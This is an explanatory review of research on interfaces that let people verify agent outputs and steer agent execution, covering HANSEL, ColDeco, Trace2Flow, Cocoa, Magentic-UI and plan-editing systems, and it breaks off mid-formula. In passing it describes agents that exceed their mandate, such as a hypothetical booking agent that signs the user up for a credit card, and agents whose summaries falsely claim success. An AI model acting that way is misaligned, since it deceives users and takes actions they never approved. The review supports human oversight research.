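# Interfaces for overseeing AI agents in knowledge work: verifying outputs and steering execution

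## What it means to oversee an agent, and the two lines of research

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a code runner. An agent asked for a sales forecast may open three files, clean the data, write the formulas and return a finished workbook, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. People now give agents office work, research and programming, but remain responsible for the results. Overseeing an agent means understanding and controlling its work well enough to take that responsibility. Researchers in human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, build and test interfaces intended to make this possible.

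The need for oversight has grown as agents take on longer tasks. In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the person who set the task is usually away while they work. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents almost every day. Their agents' runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours, and most participants reported spending an hour or more afterwards working out what the agent had done. One participant spent 30 minutes to an hour studying the results of runs that took 5 to 30 minutes. These are estimates from a small group of heavy users, but they suggest that reviewing an agent's work can take longer than the agent took to do it.

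Suh and colleagues sketch a case that shows why the review is slow. A researcher asks an agent to find out why a prompting technique helps on some tests and fails on others, and goes home. By morning the agent has read more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. It has also made two choices on its own that the findings depend on. It narrowed six families of models to two, and it adopted a scoring rule that threw out partially correct answers.

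### How an agent works, and what its user sees

The user states a goal. The agent turns the goal into a plan, takes an action (a click, a search, a few lines of code), receives an observation in return (a new page, a table, an error message) and uses that observation to pick the next action. The cycle repeats until the agent treats the goal as met and returns a result. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, a study of how people check web agents, write a run as an ordered list of steps:

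T = ⟨s₁, …, sₙ⟩, with sᵢ = (oᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ, uᵢ)

Here oᵢ is what the agent observed at step i, rᵢ is the reasoning it wrote down, aᵢ is the action it took, and uᵢ is the address of the page where it acted. The trace is the record of these steps as an interface shows it to the user. The written reasoning should be read with some caution, because a language model's account of its own process can be inaccurate.

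Users can see some stages of the loop better than others. They know what goal they typed but cannot see how the agent interpreted it. Some agents show an editable plan, which lists the steps they intend to take. According to *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026), most agents that operate ordinary software through the screen keep their planning internal once the work begins, so they can reinterpret the request halfway through without giving any sign of it.

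Actions and observations are more often visible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) note that agent systems often provide a trace for this purpose. But a trace can be hard to read. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) asked a team of five agents how many at bats the Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season had that year. The agents exchanged 71 messages, producing a log of 6,368 words, and got the answer wrong. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but they have also moved on to far longer tasks.

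At the end of a run, the user gets an artifact, which is whatever the agent made or changed, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a program. It usually comes with a summary written by the agent. The artifact can leave out a lot. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, lists what a user needs to learn: before the run, what the agent can do and what it is about to do; during the run, what it is doing; and afterwards, whether it reached the goal and what else it changed. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card, because the card brings a better deal. The user would find nothing wrong with the ticket and would not learn about the card by inspecting it.

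### Verifying and steering: a worked example

Verification is judging whether an agent's output, or one of its steps, is correct and fits what the user wanted. Steering is changing what the agent will do next, by editing its plan, correcting a step, answering a question or taking over.

Suppose a sales manager asks a spreadsheet agent for the expected revenue from four open deals. Expected revenue is the value of each deal multiplied by its probability of closing, added up over all the deals:

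E = Σ pᵢvᵢ

Three of the deals are worth $100,000 at 50%, $40,000 at 75% and $50,000 at 20%. The fourth is worth $200,000, and its probability cell is blank because the salesperson has not filled it in. The agent drops the row with the blank, adds $50,000, $30,000 and $10,000, and writes $90,000 in the total cell. Because the total is a sum, dropping the row has the same effect as giving the largest deal a probability of zero. If the company usually counts unassessed deals at 25%, the right total is $140,000. This is a silent defect, an error that triggers no warning and leaves the output looking right.

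A verifier starts from the $90,000 total. She could check which rows the formula covers, count the rows that went into the total, recalculate it another way, or look through the trace for the step that removed incomplete rows. Any of these would expose the problem. She would probably spot it at a glance with four deals, but with 400 she would have to suspect that blanks matter before any of these checks seemed worth her time.

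A steerer can correct the problem before the agent produces the number. If the plan contains the line "remove rows with missing values", she can change it to "count blanks at 25% and list them for me". If the agent stops at a checkpoint, where it waits for the user to confirm or correct the work so far, she can reject the step or type in the missing probability herself. But this depends on the plan stating the decision explicitly. If it reads "clean the data, then compute the total", she will very likely approve it because she can't see anything to object to.

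Verifying and steering also depend on each other. A user has to judge a step before she can sensibly correct it, and Bansal and colleagues argue more generally that users who cannot verify an agent's behavior may be unable to steer it away from serious mistakes. A user who finds the missing row but cannot redirect the agent has to fix the sheet by hand.

Perhaps at this company a blank means that the deal is dead, in which case $90,000 is correct. Checking the arithmetic cannot settle this, because it depends on what the manager meant, and she may not have thought about blanks at all.

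### The three gulfs

Designers had terms for these difficulties long before AI agents. *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013; first published in 1988) describes two gulfs that people face when they use a device. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to get the device to do something. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out what it did and whether that was what the person wanted. Norman's example is a filing cabinet with a stuck drawer. He could tell from the handle that he should pull, but when pulling failed, he couldn't tell what to try next (execution). When he twisted and pushed at the cabinet, he couldn't tell whether he was getting any closer to opening the drawer (evaluation).

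Norman divides an action into seven stages: forming a goal; then planning, specifying and performing the action; then perceiving what happened, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal. An agent takes over planning, specifying and performing. The user still forms the goal and carries out the last three stages, but now has to evaluate work that the agent planned and performed. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) describes the same shift for language models generally. The gulf of execution narrows because the user no longer has to specify actions, while the gulf of evaluation may widen.

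They also added a third gulf, the gulf of envisioning, which is the distance between what a person first has in mind and a request that anticipates what the model can do with it. It has three parts. In the capability gap, users cannot say how the task should be done. In the instruction gap, they cannot word what they want so that the model interprets it correctly. In the intentionality gap, they do not know what to expect of the output.

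The intentionality gap matters most for oversight. Someone who writes a retirement toast has to plan it, and planning gives her a sense of what a good one would contain. Someone who types "write a toast for Taylor" goes straight to judging the result and has nothing to measure it against. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that such users may come to rely on the model too much. Researchers who study agents usually call this overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish the intentionality gap from the gulf of evaluation, which comes from unclear system feedback and which a better display can narrow. The intentionality gap arises because the user never formed an intention, so a clearer report of what happened does not narrow it. In the sales manager's case, an interface that highlights the formula would show that it skips blanks, but she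 would still have to decide what a blank means. The argument rests on cognitive theory and an analysis of existing interfaces, not on an experiment, but the revenue case suggests that the distinction is real.

It is natural to pair research on verification with the gulf of evaluation and research on steering with the gulf of execution. Where does envisioning go? Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, discuss it under steering, on the ground that people cannot steer toward something they are unable to specify. That is true, but it is only half of the matter. In their own preliminary study, eight people worked with a spreadsheet agent that paused at every step:

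- Four complained that the logic of the computation stayed out of sight behind the values (evaluation).
- Five hesitated to correct a step because they could not predict what the correction would change later on (execution).
- Three struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions, and all eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" because they were often unsure what to scrutinize (envisioning).

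The third gulf concerns both lines of research because it includes not knowing what to ask for, which is a steering problem, and not knowing what to scrutinize, which is a verification problem. The verification problem was more common in this small group. A tool that helps with only one of these problems will address only part of the gulf.

### Two lines of research, two questions

The same paper divides earlier work into two lines, interfaces that help people interpret and verify what an agent produced and interfaces that help people steer its execution. The verification line includes WaitGPT, which turns a data-analysis agent's code into a diagram as the agent writes it, and ColDeco, which breaks a generated spreadsheet formula into intermediate columns. The steering line includes Cocoa and Magentic-UI, two systems with editable plans. Sabouri and colleagues present their own spreadsheet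 agent, Pista, as a way to build verification into execution.

This division works well enough as an introduction for newcomers, but some systems don't fit neatly on one side. The paper that introduced WaitGPT has "Monitoring and Steering" in its title. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) is in the steering group but has both activities in its title. Even the plain chat system that Kazemitabaar and colleagues built for comparison supported both. Users verified by reading the code and inspecting intermediate variables, and they steered by asking follow-up questions. Sabouri and colleagues classify Magentic-UI as a steering system, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as a system for verification during execution.

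The two labels each combine two distinctions: what the user acts on (the output or the execution) and when (while the agent works or after it has finished). "Verifying outputs" suggests a person checking a finished product, and "steering execution" suggests a person intervening in a live run. Combining the distinctions can cause confusion. Sabouri and colleagues describe WaitGPT as helping people monitor and steer an agent in real time, but shortly afterwards they write that earlier tools, including WaitGPT, assume that the user's role begins after the agent acts. Perhaps they mean that the user comes in after each single act, but that is also true of most corrections made during a run. Suh and colleagues avoid the problem by sorting interfaces by time alone.

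Separating the two questions reveals two kinds of oversight that are easy to miss from the labels. One is verifying the output while the agent is still working. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an interface for long-running agents with one-click previews of the agent's working files and a feed of its activity. The sales manager could open the half-built workbook and question the $90,000 before the agent based a hiring plan on it.

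The other is repairing the execution after the run is over. Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, which saves the state of the agents before each message. A user who finds the point where a failed run went wrong can reset the agents to that point, edit the message and let them continue. The 14 participants in their study mostly added more detailed instructions, simplified the task or changed the plan. The tool is for developers, and the participants were diagnosing runs that had failed, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would notice a failure.

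| | While the agent works | After it has finished |
|---|---|---|
| **The user acts on the output** | *AgentGUI*: open the files as the agent produces them | HANSEL (Zhang and colleagues): check an answer against the web pages behind it |
| **The user acts on the execution** | PLOVER (Venkatesan and colleagues): edit the steps that the agent has still to take | AGDebugger (Epperson and colleagues): rewind a failed run, edit a message and run it again |

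The table classifies each system by one feature, but most also have features that fit another category. For example, *AgentGUI* also lets a person redirect the agent mid-turn, and HANSEL lets a person correct a mistaken search on the page where it appears.

The difference between the columns matters more in practice than the difference between the rows. The user can repair the revenue total afterward because a spreadsheet will recalculate, but if the agent had already emailed the forecast to the board, rewinding the agent would not recall the email. The left-hand column, however, requires the user to be present while the agent works. Zhang and colleagues argue that people use agents to avoid tedious or time-consuming tasks, so an interface that needs their attention throughout removes much of the benefit. Sabouri and colleagues argue for earlier involvement because, by the time the agent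 has finished, its decisions have compounded into a result that shows little trace of them.

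## The case for checking the finished work

Advocates of post-hoc review, or verification after the agent has finished, argue that people delegate a task to be free of it, so oversight should be short and come at the end. The agent works alone and returns a result, and the interface helps the user decide within a few minutes whether to accept it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that people hand over tasks they are able to do themselves. If so, they usually know enough to judge the result.

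Some developers already work roughly this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025. The developers talked about post-hoc review more than any other kind of oversight. They rarely watched an agent in real time, and a few who had tried to correct one during a run found that this didn't work well. One said that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

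Most of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents may also take correction better now than they did in 2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could skip watching the agent because they had already divided the work into small pieces and discussed a plan with it. This preparation was itself a good deal of oversight, in addition to their review at the end.

### How people check an AI's analysis

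Research on data analysis examined how people check AI output before agents were common. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) opens with an invented example in which a company asks an AI assistant how many of the products it sold in November were returned. The assistant's code runs and its explanation reads well, but it answers 5 when the right answer is 2, because it counted units and the company meant distinct products.

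They then watched 22 analysts check answers of this kind. The analysts could read the assistant's explanation and code and open the original table, the intermediate tables and the result. They made 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses, and used two approaches. They followed the procedure to see what the AI had done, or examined the data to see whether the numbers made sense. They began with the procedure in 41 of the 52 checks. Once they had noticed a possible problem, they turned to the data to test it in 17 of 31 cases.

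The analysts seldom relied on only one kind of material. In 41 of the 52 checks, analysts who were following the procedure also looked at the data to support their reading. Gu and colleagues therefore advise designers to link the two, so that selecting a line of code shows the rows it changed. They also advise that assistants state their assumptions, because participants often spotted errors faster when the assistant had written down how it interpreted a column.

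One participant in this study, working on the returned-products question, looked through the original data but used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The participant accepted the assistant's answer because it matched this expectation. The check was circular, since both came from the same misreading. A record of the agent's process can mislead reviewers in this way whenever they use it to decide what the correct answer is, and not just to find out what the agent did.

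The researchers had put an error in the tutorial to make people vigilant. The study therefore describes how analysts check when they expect trouble.

ColDeco, a spreadsheet tool from the same period, goes further by rearranging the work so that faults are easier to see. In *COLDECO*, Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023) give the example of an analyst who asks a language model for a column of people's initials. The generated code joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names. The top rows look fine, but the code returns nothing for two of the 11 people because they have no middle name.

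ColDeco offers two ways to find this error. The analyst can split the new column into helper columns, which hold the intermediate results. One click gives a column for the first two initials and another for the last. A second click separates the first initial from the middle one, and the empty cells show where the calculation broke. She can also look at summary rows. The tool gives every value in a row, including the intermediate values, a few simple tags, such as whether it is missing or positive. It then groups rows with matching tags and displays one row from each group with a count. Here it produces a group of nine correct rows and a group of two incorrect ones.

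Summary rows would suit the sales manager with 400 deals. If the agent had calculated expected revenue for each deal, the deals with a blank probability would have appeared as a separate group, and she would not have needed to suspect that blanks mattered. But ColDeco works on generated columns, so it would not have helped with a single total.

Ferdowsi and colleagues tested the tool with 24 spreadsheet users, who each judged four generated columns, two of them faulty. They had up to seven minutes per task and could use helper columns on half of the tasks. Helper columns did not significantly improve their diagnoses. On one faulty task, six of the 12 people with helper columns reached the wrong verdict, compared with three of the 12 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants still liked helper columns, rating them about 4.5 out of 5, and one called the feature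 a "show-your-work button". The researchers blame the time limit and the awkwardness of that task, which required users to expand the formula four times to reach the bug. They may well be right, but the benefit is still unproven.

*Co-audit* (2023) presents ColDeco as an example of a broader class of tools for double-checking AI output. It describes these tools as complementing prompting techniques, which help a person write the request, by helping her check the response.

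### What summaries, links and logs leave out

Unlike a formula, which sits in one place, a web agent's work is spread over many pages the user never saw. She usually gets some combination of a written summary, links to sources and a log of the run.

The summary is the quickest to read, but it can be wrong because the model writes it. An agent that failed to set a filter may still report that it found a product meeting every requirement. The user can discover this only by reviewing the run, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that plausible explanations make people think less about the answer.

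Links are better evidence because they lead to the page itself, but they usually open it in its default state. If the agent sorted the listings by price and restricted them to one neighborhood after the page loaded, a user who follows the link may see neither setting. She then has to reconstruct both before she can check the answer against what the agent had on the screen.

A full log leaves out much less, so it is slow to read. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 recorded runs, or trajectories, from two sets of test tasks for web agents. Two researchers went through all 1,177 steps and marked those that a person would need in order to trace or verify the answer, such as a search query, a chosen filter or a price. Only 297 steps qualified, or about three of the 12 steps in an average run. The rest were page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

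These runs came from fairly weak agents, which got about 40% of the tasks right, and a better agent might waste fewer steps.

### How HANSEL selects and replays the evidence

HANSEL, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, aims to keep the quarter that matters and to restore what links lose. It takes the finished run T, the ordered list of steps, and groups neighboring steps that share an address into pages:

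P(T) = ⟨p₁, …, pₘ⟩

An agent that visits one page, moves to another and comes back has produced three pages by this count.

Next, a language model receives the user's request, the agent's answer and the list of pages. It selects the evidence pages, a subset E(T) ⊆ P(T), and copies out the exact words or settings on each page that bear on the answer. It is instructed to drop blocked pages, repeated information and abandoned plans, but the evidence does not have to show that the answer is correct. This matters because a model that looked for support would tend to pass over the page on which the agent went wrong.

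HANSEL then reopens each selected page in a built-in browser. It repeats the agent's recorded typing, clicks, scrolling and filter choices until the page is back in the state the agent saw, and highlights the relevant parts in red. The user can view all the pages side by side or go through them in order.

The replayed page is live, so the user can also correct the answer there. In the main example, a student asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on Apartments.com, and the agent returns an address. The replayed page shows that the agent searched in Highland Park, a different city, but set the student filter correctly and sorted the prices from low to high. The student changes the location to Detroit, keeps the other settings, and reads the new result from the top of the list.

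Sometimes there is nothing to replay. One agent was asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from its training, without consulting a page. HANSEL would display no evidence for that answer, which would usefully warn the user that the agent hadn't looked it up.

Zhang and colleagues compared HANSEL's selection with the pages that the two researchers had marked by hand as evidence. HANSEL cut 497 pages to 227, of which 80.2% were evidence (precision). It found 86.3% of the 211 evidence pages (recall) and missed 29. The missed pages are more worrying than the irrelevant ones, because a missed page may contain the mistake, while an irrelevant one only takes up a few seconds of the user's time.

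HANSEL has a further limitation that would remain even with perfect recall, because it defines evidence as the path that led to the agent's answer. If the agent started on the right site, met an obstacle and settled for a worse site, the user needs to know about the abandoned search, but the rules exclude it. A selection of visited pages also can't include a page that the agent should have opened but didn't.

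### Faster checks, and more confident ones

Zhang and colleagues recruited 14 people through a university and gave each of them eight answers from web agents, four right and four wrong. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the answer they believed was correct. They used HANSEL for half of the tasks and an ordinary chat interface with source links for the other half. The full step-by-step log was available in both.

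| | HANSEL | Chat with links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, correctly completed tasks | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Correct submissions, all tasks | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The time saving is statistically significant, and is about the same size when the tasks people got wrong are included. The recordings suggest that people took longer with the chat interface because they kept switching to their own browser to repeat the agent's searches by hand. With HANSEL, they finished half of their successful checks without leaving the interface, compared with two of 42 with the chat interface.

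The difference in accuracy is not statistically significant. On the tasks where the agent was wrong, 19 of 28 submissions were correct in one condition and 17 of 28 in the other. A study this small could not have detected a moderate improvement or harm.

Confidence, however, rose significantly. Some participants started their own investigation from the evidence pages, but others accepted the answer after confirming only that the agent had taken the expected actions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the danger of trusting the evidence too much. Participants who felt quite sure still submitted a wrong answer in nearly a third of the cases where the agent had made a mistake.

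HANSEL makes checking faster, but there is no good evidence yet that people check better with it. Speed still matters a lot to the case for checking finished work, because someone who can check an answer in two minutes may do it on days when she would have skipped a three-minute check. The experiment could not test this, because the researchers asked people to submit correct answers and stayed with them throughout.

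### Reviewing a run as a diagram

There is stronger evidence from office tasks that a record of the finished run can help people catch mistakes, though the record is of a different kind. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trace2Flow, which turns a completed run into a post-task workflow, a diagram in which each box is an operation and each line shows which result feeds into which later step. Products such as n8n and Zapier have long used similar diagrams to let people set up automations in advance. Trace2Flow draws the diagram afterward, which leaves the agent free to do the task in its own way.

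A language model builds the diagram from the trace, using only operations that match tools the agent used. The reviewer can open any box to see its inputs and outputs, change its settings and run it again. The sales manager might find a box between the spreadsheet and the total that received four deals and passed on three.

Wu and colleagues asked 20 people who used agents at least weekly to judge whether an agent had completed a task. Each person judged two or three tasks. They always saw the prompt, a progress checklist and the output, and in half of the 46 sessions they could also open the diagram. The researchers replayed recorded runs so that everyone given the same task saw the same mistake. Some mistakes were the agent's, and others were in the prompt, which did not match the written description of what the user needed.

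People judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and in 7 of 23 without it, a significant difference. They also understood the process better, answering 82% of questions about it correctly on average, compared with 57%. The results varied a good deal with the type of mistake:

| Mistake in the run | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
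| The prompt swapped the articles meant for Slack with those meant for a spreadsheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out the separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the existing reviews but added old ones again | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The groups are tiny, but the pattern makes sense. The swapped articles appeared in the diagram as lines leading to the wrong places, and the forgotten sheet as a missing branch. The fictional town wasn't visible there, because the box for screening candidates looks the same whether or not the town exists. To catch that error, the reviewer has to read the CV and question whether the town is real.

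People judged wrongly in both sessions where they looked only at the diagram, and looking only at the output led to one correct judgment in ten. They did best when they compared sources, for instance by checking the prompt against the spreadsheet or by rerunning one step and comparing the results. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, and in 11 of 13 when they also had the diagram. But participants chose for themselves whether to compare sources, so those who did may simply have been more careful. One participant who had wrongly approved the CV screening likened the output to a bank statement, where people accept the summary without checking every entry.

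The study's headline result may look better than it should because every run contained a mistake. A reviewer whom the diagram merely made more suspicious would have scored well, and the study could not count false alarms. This concern is eased somewhat because most people who caught the two prompt errors pointed to the diagram when they explained how. Still, a future study should include some runs in which the agent made no mistakes, as the HANSEL experiment did.

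Trace2Flow also lets a person keep a workflow they have checked and adapt it to the next similar task, so one careful review serves several runs. Wu and colleagues gave participants a related follow-up task after each review, such as screening the same candidates for another job. When participants had the workflow, they adapted the diagram and ran it again; otherwise, they wrote a new prompt with the old one in front of them. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the workflow and 13 of 23 with the prompt. The differences in success, time, and perceived difficulty were not significant.

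Nine of the 20 participants preferred to adapt the workflow, six preferred to edit the prompt, and five said it depended on the task. The diagram suited small changes, because people could see which box to alter, while the prompt suited larger ones. Reusing a workflow is therefore workable, but has not yet been shown to have an advantage. It also makes the first review more important, because people misjudged about a third of the runs even with the diagram, and a mistake they approve may recur every time they use the workflow.

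### When a late repair is cheap

Critics object that reviewing work after the run comes too late, and Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participation during the run should replace it.

But catching an error late is a problem only if the error becomes much harder to fix while the user waits. In the Detroit case, the agent made its mistake early, and the student still corrected it at the end by changing one field. Rerunning the whole task would have taken mostly the agent's time. The developers who gave up on redirecting their agents had to restart anyway, so noticing the error halfway through would have saved them part of a run but required them to monitor the agent as it worked.

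The argument is weaker for long runs. Runs in HANSEL's test set averaged 12 steps, and Wu and colleagues based their tasks on workflows whose longest paths had five to ten steps. Neither study shows that a short review is possible for a run like the overnight research project that Suh and colleagues describe. Repeated review is also a lot of work. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt they had to reread all the code after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else. Under this pressure, people take shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

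Whether a late repair is possible at all depends on what the agent changed. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have a complete record of that state, the person making the repair must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

A private file with a saved copy can meet all three, but time still matters if other people are working on the same file. In experiments, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a text file, had a later writer add legitimate changes, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the later work. Merging the versions kept both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. They found the same problem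 in a database, where deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, which would make the loss hard to notice.

Disclosure is worse, because a backup can't undo it. Readers of a public message still know what it said after the user deletes it. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how far a person can reverse their effects. They put 333 in the most harmless class, which includes tools that only read information. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the most serious class, which includes any tool that delivers content to outsiders. These are draft ratings, and when one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI help, about half of the ratings in the sample changed, nearly all of them toward the more serious end. The count also doesn't measure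 how often agents use each tool. Even so, irreversible actions are not rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, finds that systems seldom support rollback of any kind, and least often for outside effects such as payments and deletions.

An advocate of post-hoc review can accept this and keep most of the position. The agent can write the email to the board and leave it in the drafts folder, or fill the shopping cart without paying. The user then reviews the finished work before anything irreversible happens. This works as long as the irreversible action comes last. It doesn't work for an agent negotiating a delivery date with a supplier, which has to send its first message before it can know what to write in the second.

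## The case for steering the agent while it works

Advocates of steering argue that in much ordinary work, as in the negotiation with the supplier, a review at the end comes too late, even when the agent sends nothing to anyone. They want the user to be able to correct the agent during the run, at the step where it goes wrong.

The main argument for steering an agent while it works is that mistakes carry over into later steps. Suppose an agent misreads a column at step 3 of a 40-step task, and every later step uses the result. A user who notices right away has to redo only that step. If she doesn't notice until the end, she has 38 steps to redo, and she first has to find the mistake, which is harder once so many later steps depend on it.

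People also change their minds when they see results. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Users Change Their Mind* that users of long-running agents naturally want to look at partial results and revise their goals. The intentionality gap makes such revisions likely. A manager who has never thought about blank cells may form a view about them as soon as she sees one, and she would rather act on that view before the agent writes the forecast.

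Agreeing on a plan beforehand helps, but Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cocoa* that it isn't enough. The results of the first steps often show that later ones need to change, so they want people to be able to move back and forth between planning and execution.

### Editing the plan and sharing its steps

Cocoa puts the agent inside the document where a researcher keeps her project notes. Before designing it, Feng and colleagues (CHI 2026) interviewed nine PhD students, who wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said of reading and trying things out that "the process is as helpful as the final result".

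Cocoa lets users assign each step of a plan to themselves or to the agent. A researcher highlights a question in her notes, the agent proposes several plans, and the one she picks appears in the document as a list. She can edit it like any other list, and a switch beside each step sets who will do it. In Feng and colleagues' example, a researcher exploring how agents could ask people for feedback leaves the laborious paper search to the agent but makes the more consequential choice of starting papers herself.

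She can run one step at a time or let the agent continue until it reaches a step assigned to her. She can also open a step's result, remove papers that don't belong and add ones the agent missed. The agent then works from her corrected list. If she changes a step so much that the rest of the plan no longer follows, Cocoa suggests new steps. Correcting a list of papers takes very little effort because she doesn't have to explain what was wrong with it.

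Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat assistant on unfinished items from their own projects. Both tools used the same underlying agent. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer and no harder to use. In a separate week-long trial, seven researchers valued the explicit division of work. But the chat assistant did not show an editable plan before it started, so, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't separate the benefit of sharing steps from the benefit of having a plan to edit. The ratings also measure how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how many mistakes they corrected.

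### Taking over and approving actions

Some steps are easier for a user to do than to explain to an agent. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an open-source system from Microsoft Research that combines an editable plan with several other controls. Co-tasking lets the user and the agent share the work, so she can take over the browser, do a step herself and hand it back. Action guards make the agent wait for her approval before certain actions.

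Requiring approval can stop an agent's action before it happens, which reviewing the output cannot. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a flight-booking agent signed the user up for a credit card. Requiring the user's approval before the agent submitted any application would have prevented this.

*Magentic-UI* justifies human involvement partly on the grounds that agents in 2025 still fell short of people in most fields, including software development. That argument has weakened as agents have improved. The argument for requiring the user's approval is more lasting, because even a very capable agent can do something its user would not have agreed to. The paper evaluates the system through benchmarks, simulated users, qualitative studies with real people and safety tests. Tests with simulated users can show that an agent benefits from help, but not that busy people would give it.

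Taking over also requires the user to stay aware of where the agent has gone wrong. Feng and colleagues criticize interruption and takeover for this reason and because both are reactive.

### Questions at ambiguous choices

Users can watch an agent less closely if it stops to ask them about choices. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent for blind and low-vision people, who may not be able to see on the screen that the agent is about to make a choice for them. At each step, the agent uses the user's command, the visible interface and its own earlier actions to decide whether to pause or proceed.

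The people who tried it differed in what they wanted. Some steps called for an immediate stop, while the agent could carry on through routine ones. The researchers therefore propose replacing the yes-or-no rule with a score. Written as a formula, the agent would pause at step s when

u(s) > θ

Here u(s) combines the agent's uncertainty about the interface with the user's sensitivity to that kind of step, and θ is a threshold the system learns for each user and context. A payment form would have a lower threshold than scrolling, so the agent would pause there more readily. It would then show the ranked alternatives side by side and invite the user to explain her choice. The researchers propose this as future work and have not tested it.

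An agent's questions help only if it recognizes that it faces a choice. The spreadsheet agent that dropped the deal with the blank probability may have treated that as routine cleaning, in which case its uncertainty would have been low and it would have had no reason to ask. Users therefore need some other way to find the mistakes an agent makes with confidence.

### Changing part of a plan

A user who spots a mistake in a plan can describe the change she wants or make it by hand. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these options using AMBIPOM, a prototype that coordinates agents for code, mathematics, search and commonsense questions. AMBIPOM draws the plan as a graph, with a box for each subtask and an arrow wherever one subtask needs the result of another.

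The user can type feedback on the whole plan, and a language model rewrites all of it. She can also select one part and give targeted feedback on that. If P is the plan and S is the selected part, the new plan is

P′ = planner(S, feedback) ⊕ (P \ S)

P \ S is everything she did not select, and ⊕ means that the system joins the new part to the rest. Finally, she can edit the structure herself. She can add, delete or reconnect boxes one at a time, or merge several boxes or split one, with or without the model's help.

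Thirteen people from an industry research lab each worked on eight questions, starting from plans that could contain errors. For half of the questions they had every control, and for the other half only feedback on the whole plan and basic manual edits. He and colleagues expected the extra controls to produce better plans, but participants made slightly better plans with only the basic ones. Among the extra controls, targeted feedback reduced the number of exchanges with the planner, and merging and splitting took less mental effort than editing boxes one by one.

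Participants chose between the controls by weighing effort against risk. Manual edits gave them control but took work. Giving feedback on the whole plan was easy, but one participant compared it to "rolling a dice" because the model might break something that had been right. As a compromise, many preferred merging and splitting with the model's help.

A separate benchmark helps to explain why targeted feedback disappointed. He and colleagues took 200 correct plans, damaged them in known ways to make 1,150 test cases, and asked a language model to repair them. When they ran the repaired plans for the arithmetic problems, feedback on the whole plan led to the right answer in 84% of cases, and targeted feedback in about 55%. Most of the difference came from cases where the plan's structure had to change. When a step was missing, for example, the success rates were 86% for feedback on the whole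 plan and 13% for targeted feedback. When the model only had to reword a step, targeted feedback did slightly better, at 90% against 86%.

With targeted feedback, the model received only the selected part of the plan, but a new step usually has to fit with the steps before and after it. Giving the model the full plan raised the average for targeted feedback to about 66%. Rewriting the whole plan was also less risky than participants feared, because the model left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average for every type of repair. But the benchmark's feedback identified the exact steps to change, and a hurried user might be less specific.

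These results complicate the claim that an error is easiest to correct where it arises. Pointing to the faulty step may be easiest for the user, but the agent still needs the rest of the plan to correct it properly.

### Correcting a run without starting again

Plover, a system that Venkatesan and colleagues published in July 2026, applies this idea after the agent has started work. In their example, a compliance analyst's agent copies figures from a spreadsheet and a PDF into a long form and enters a number in the wrong field. When she types a correction, an ordinary agent regenerates most of the workflow, including parts that were already right.

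Plover avoids this by keeping the plan in view throughout the run and dividing it in two:

Pₜ = (Cₜ, Uₜ)

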